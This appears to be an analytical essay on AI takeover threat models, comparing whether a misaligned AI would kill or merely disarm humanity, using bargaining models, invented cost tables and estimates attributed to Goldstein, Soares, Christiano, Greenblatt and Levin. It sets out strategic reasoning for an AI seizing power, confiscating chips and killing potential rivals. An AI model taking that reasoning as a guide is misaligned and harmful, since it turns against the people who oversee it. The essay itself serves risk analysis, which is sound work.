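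People with useful knowledge remain dangerous to an AI even after it has taken everything else from them, because a chip engineer who has lost a factory can help build another. But the danger fades if nobody can practise. Chipmakers pass on much of their skill through apprenticeship, and after a 40-year ban on chipmaking, most people who had ever made an advanced chip would be retired or dead. Their successors would have to relearn the craft from books, which the AI might also have destroyed.

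### Disarming compared with killing

Disarmed people need food, space and guards for as long as the AI keeps them alive. Providing these would take a tiny share of the resources of an AI with access to the Sun's energy, since all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would not need much energy compared with the person's own body. The share would be much larger for an AI that had only just taken over and was still running on the Earth's existing power stations, but it would probably still need human labour then.

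The AI also has to consider the chance of failure. People would desperately resist an attempt to kill everyone if they discovered it in time, whereas some might give up their chips without a fight. But if the AI only disarmed people, they might later rebuild in secret, since no monitoring is perfect. The invented figures below show how these risks could compare for a weaker and a stronger AI. Everything the AI controls is worth 100, so a 1 percent chance of defeat is an expected loss of 1.

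| | Weaker AI, killing | Weaker AI, disarming | Stronger AI, killing | Stronger AI, disarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from defeat during the attempt | 5 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss from people rebuilding later | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Upkeep | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Almost 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4.1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The weaker AI does better by disarming people, because trying to kill them is more likely to end in its own defeat. The stronger AI does better by killing them, but gains only 0.01, a ten-thousandth of everything it has. It would disarm them instead if it valued their survival more than that. Different figures could reverse either result. For example, if people fought just as hard to keep their chips as to stay alive, the weaker AI would no longer do better by disarming them.

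Killing is also irreversible. Mao Zedong purged Deng Xiaoping in the 1960s but left him alive, which allowed Mao to change his mind later. He brought Deng back in 1973 because China needed an able administrator, then purged him again in 1976 and died a few months later. Because Mao had spared him, Deng was able to return to power and dismantle much of what Mao had built.

An AI in Mao's place could also choose between killing people and disarming them. If it was unsure whether it would still need their work or knowledge, disarming them would let it postpone the decision, since it could still kill them later. It could also watch for a second attempt to build a rival, which Mao could not do after his death. However, people would understand that the AI could still kill them after they disarmed, and this would affect how they responded to a demand to disarm.

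### Why people might refuse to give up their means of resistance

Goldstein analyses a possible war between AI and humanity using a standard model that treats war as a failure to bargain. Two sides compete for resources worth 1. Fighting destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest. A side with a probability *p* of winning can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and its opponent can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the 1 they could divide peacefully, so there is always some division that both prefer to fighting.

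Suppose an AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources. The AI can expect 56 percent of the original resources from the war, and people can expect 24 percent. Both would be better off with any deal that gave the AI between 56 and 76 percent.

War can still break out if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI believes it has a 90 percent chance and people believe they have a 60 percent chance, the AI will hold out for a share of 0.72 and people for 0.48, which together exceed the total available. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI because they have never fought before, tests of AI ability are a poor guide to performance in a war, and each side would have a reason to bluff.

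Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may be unable to trust a deal. Suppose they are evenly matched this year, but from next year the AI would have a 95 percent chance of winning. The resources they are competing for yield 1 unit a year for ten years, and a war would destroy 20 percent of that. If people fight now, they can expect 0.4 units a year, or 4 in total. If they wait, the AI will need to offer them only 0.04 a year from next year to keep the peace, so even if it gave them everything this year, they would end up with 1.36. The AI could promise them more in later years, and both sides would gain if it kept the promise, but nothing would force it to, so people do better to fight now.

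Here the AI grows stronger whatever the two sides agree to, but sometimes the deal itself changes how strong each side is. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch. Accepting one would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and giving it up would do the same to people. A demand that people hand over their advanced chips has the same problem. They would then have only the AI's promise to leave them alone, and no way to punish it for breaking that promise. Taizu's commanders also gave up their army in return for a promise, but Taizu still needed other officers, who would have noticed if he had broken his promise.

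An attacker can also limit itself to taking away an enemy's weapons. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed the reactor without trying to conquer Iraq. But Goldstein doubts that people and AI could keep a war within such limits. Countries hold back partly because they recognise the same boundaries, such as a border, a ban on certain weapons or the difference between soldiers and civilians, and each side can retaliate in kind if the other crosses one. An AI might have no civilians or cities for people to threaten in return. Its data centres might also stand inside human cities, where people could not attack them without endangering themselves. A war that began with the confiscation of chips could therefore become a war of extermination even if neither side wanted one.

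Goldstein limits his analysis to AI about as powerful as humanity, because strategic models don't apply to conflicts as lopsided as a person stepping on an anthill. Under the formulas, if the AI has a 99.9999 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy a millionth of the resources, it will concede at most two millionths of them to avoid fighting.

Two millionths of the Sun's output is still more than 4,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it might be enough for people to live on. But a system that strong could take people's chips by force, without their agreement. Their inability to make a binding promise would then matter much less, because they would have no power left to break it. The commitment problem is therefore a reason to expect killing mainly while the two sides are close enough in strength to hurt each other. Once the AI is much stronger, people's survival depends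 on whether it has its own reason to leave them alive.

### Deaths that would not be a purge

Disarming people would remove the motive for a purge, but it would not protect them from an AI that wanted the resources they live on. Soares bases most of his case on this danger. An AI could burn the living matter on Earth for energy, or surround the Sun with machines to collect its light, which would freeze the Earth. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive mostly because people like them, and he doubts an AI would like people in this way.

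The danger of a rival AI is the only part of his case that resembles a dictator's reasoning. He asks in a footnote, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Permanently disarming people would answer that question, since they would no longer be dangerous. It would not change the argument about energy, because an AI could want the Sun's light for itself whether the Earth was full of engineers or had only forests.

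Whether such deaths are likely depends on how much the AI would lose by sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the largest loss would come from delay. An AI building factories as fast as possible might make the Earth uninhabitable, so to keep people alive it would have to slow down or move them into shelters first. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach only over billions of years, so a short delay would lose the AI very little. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of its long-run resources.

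But a billionth of an enormous amount can still be large. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that if saving the Earth meant losing one galaxy, the AI would give up about a hundred billion stars. Another reader of the Redwood Research post imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. Such an AI would sacrifice up to 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, so it would give up a solar system for them but not a galaxy.

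Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern for people, one that would lead an AI to spend a small fraction of its resources on them however rich it became. He says that even people who mostly try to maximise the total good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Whether a small preference for human survival would keep people alive therefore depends on how the AI weighs it against everything else, and nobody knows how to predict this from how developers train AI today.

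Christiano makes the same point about cost in his reply to Soares. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on protecting animals they will never see or respecting gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI could easily have some preference about the civilisation that created it. Soares answers that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling people, but would then probably replace people with a version it preferred, which Soares would count as death.

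Christiano still thinks people could die, most likely because powerful AIs are fighting each other, since an AI that grew a few days faster than its enemies could take a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover, to carry out threats or to make itself safe from them. Or an AI might kill people because it dislikes them or wants the Earth for a giant data centre. He considers it less likely than any of these that an AI would kill people for resources out of complete indifference. Of all these causes, only a weak AI killing people to make itself safe from them resembles a purge.

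### How many people might die

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to every human dying within 300 years. He also counts some other outcomes as deaths, such as an AI changing people's minds so thoroughly, without their consent, that they effectively become someone else.

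He also gives separate figures for the different causes.

| Cause | What he expects | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people die on average | 15% |
| A wish to kill people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average | 25% |

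His totals come from a rough calculation. He puts the chance that everyone dies at 25 percent, and in the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die. This adds another 26 percentage points, for a total of about half.

These figures are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. For industrial expansion, for example, he guessed that an AI was about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive for keeping people alive, and that such a small motive had about an 80 percent chance of being enough. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 70 percent chance that small motives would save people from expansion, which he then adjusted for other possibilities. In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of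 humanity from about 25 to about 35 percent.

The comparison with a dictator's purge applies to only part of Greenblatt's estimate. Deaths from industrial expansion would be side effects, and an AI that wanted people dead for its own sake would not be acting out of fear. Deaths from the takeover itself are closer to a purge, because they include people whom an AI kills to secure its power. He estimates that takeover deaths add about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction, roughly a sixth of the total. That figure includes deaths from failed takeovers, so a purge alone would add less. On his view, then, an AI's fear of potential rivals might kill a great many people but is unlikely to cause extinction.

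Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning any other way. But he notes that most coups kill surprisingly few people, and that killing few is often the plotters' best strategy. An AI might similarly want to keep some human allies, or avoid provoking a stronger response while it was still gathering power. Commenters object that coup leaders need a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt answers that some dictators live off minerals and need few of their citizens. One commenter replies that these dictators still need foreigners to buy the minerals, and that mass murder can bring sanctions. These objections weaken the comparison with coups, but the argument about provocation holds as long as people can still fight back.

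He also asks how much an AI would gain from each additional death. If killing 30 percent of people would make it almost certain to win, it would have little reason to kill 90 percent. The gain would depend on how quickly the survivors could recover and whether they included the people most able to build a rival.

The AI researcher John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or near-total extinction. He argues that people who saw their world becoming uninhabitable would fight back, and would either defeat the AI early or drive it to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thinks a misaligned AI may behave irrationally, and so might not calculate how little it would lose by sparing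 people.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant of humanity in captivity. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die on average, though this figure is also a judgement.

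That last figure appears to imply that a takeover in which most people live is very unlikely. If every takeover belongs to the first two groups, and the middle group loses half of humanity on average, the expected deaths are 29 plus 4, or 33, out of 37, which is 89 percent. This calculation leaves out an AI that disarms people without killing many of them. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks that deaths from the takeover itself could range from almost nobody to a majority. His average of 35 percent in cases without extinction could therefore come from a mixture of very mild and very deadly outcomes, so he and Levin may disagree more about how often a takeover would be mild than about how deaths would be distributed.

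The comparison with airliners is weaker for purges, because a ruler can choose whom to kill and when to stop, while nobody chooses the speed and angle of a crash. Dictators in Goldring and Matthews's data purged 16 percent of their ruling bodies and executed fewer than 4 percent. Levin's argument is stronger for side effects, since an AI that changed the climate to suit its machines would not be choosing whom to kill.

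If an AI killed only the people able to build a rival AI, who are probably far fewer than 1 percent of humanity, the result would be one of Levin's outcomes with few deaths, even if the AI also confiscated everyone else's chips.
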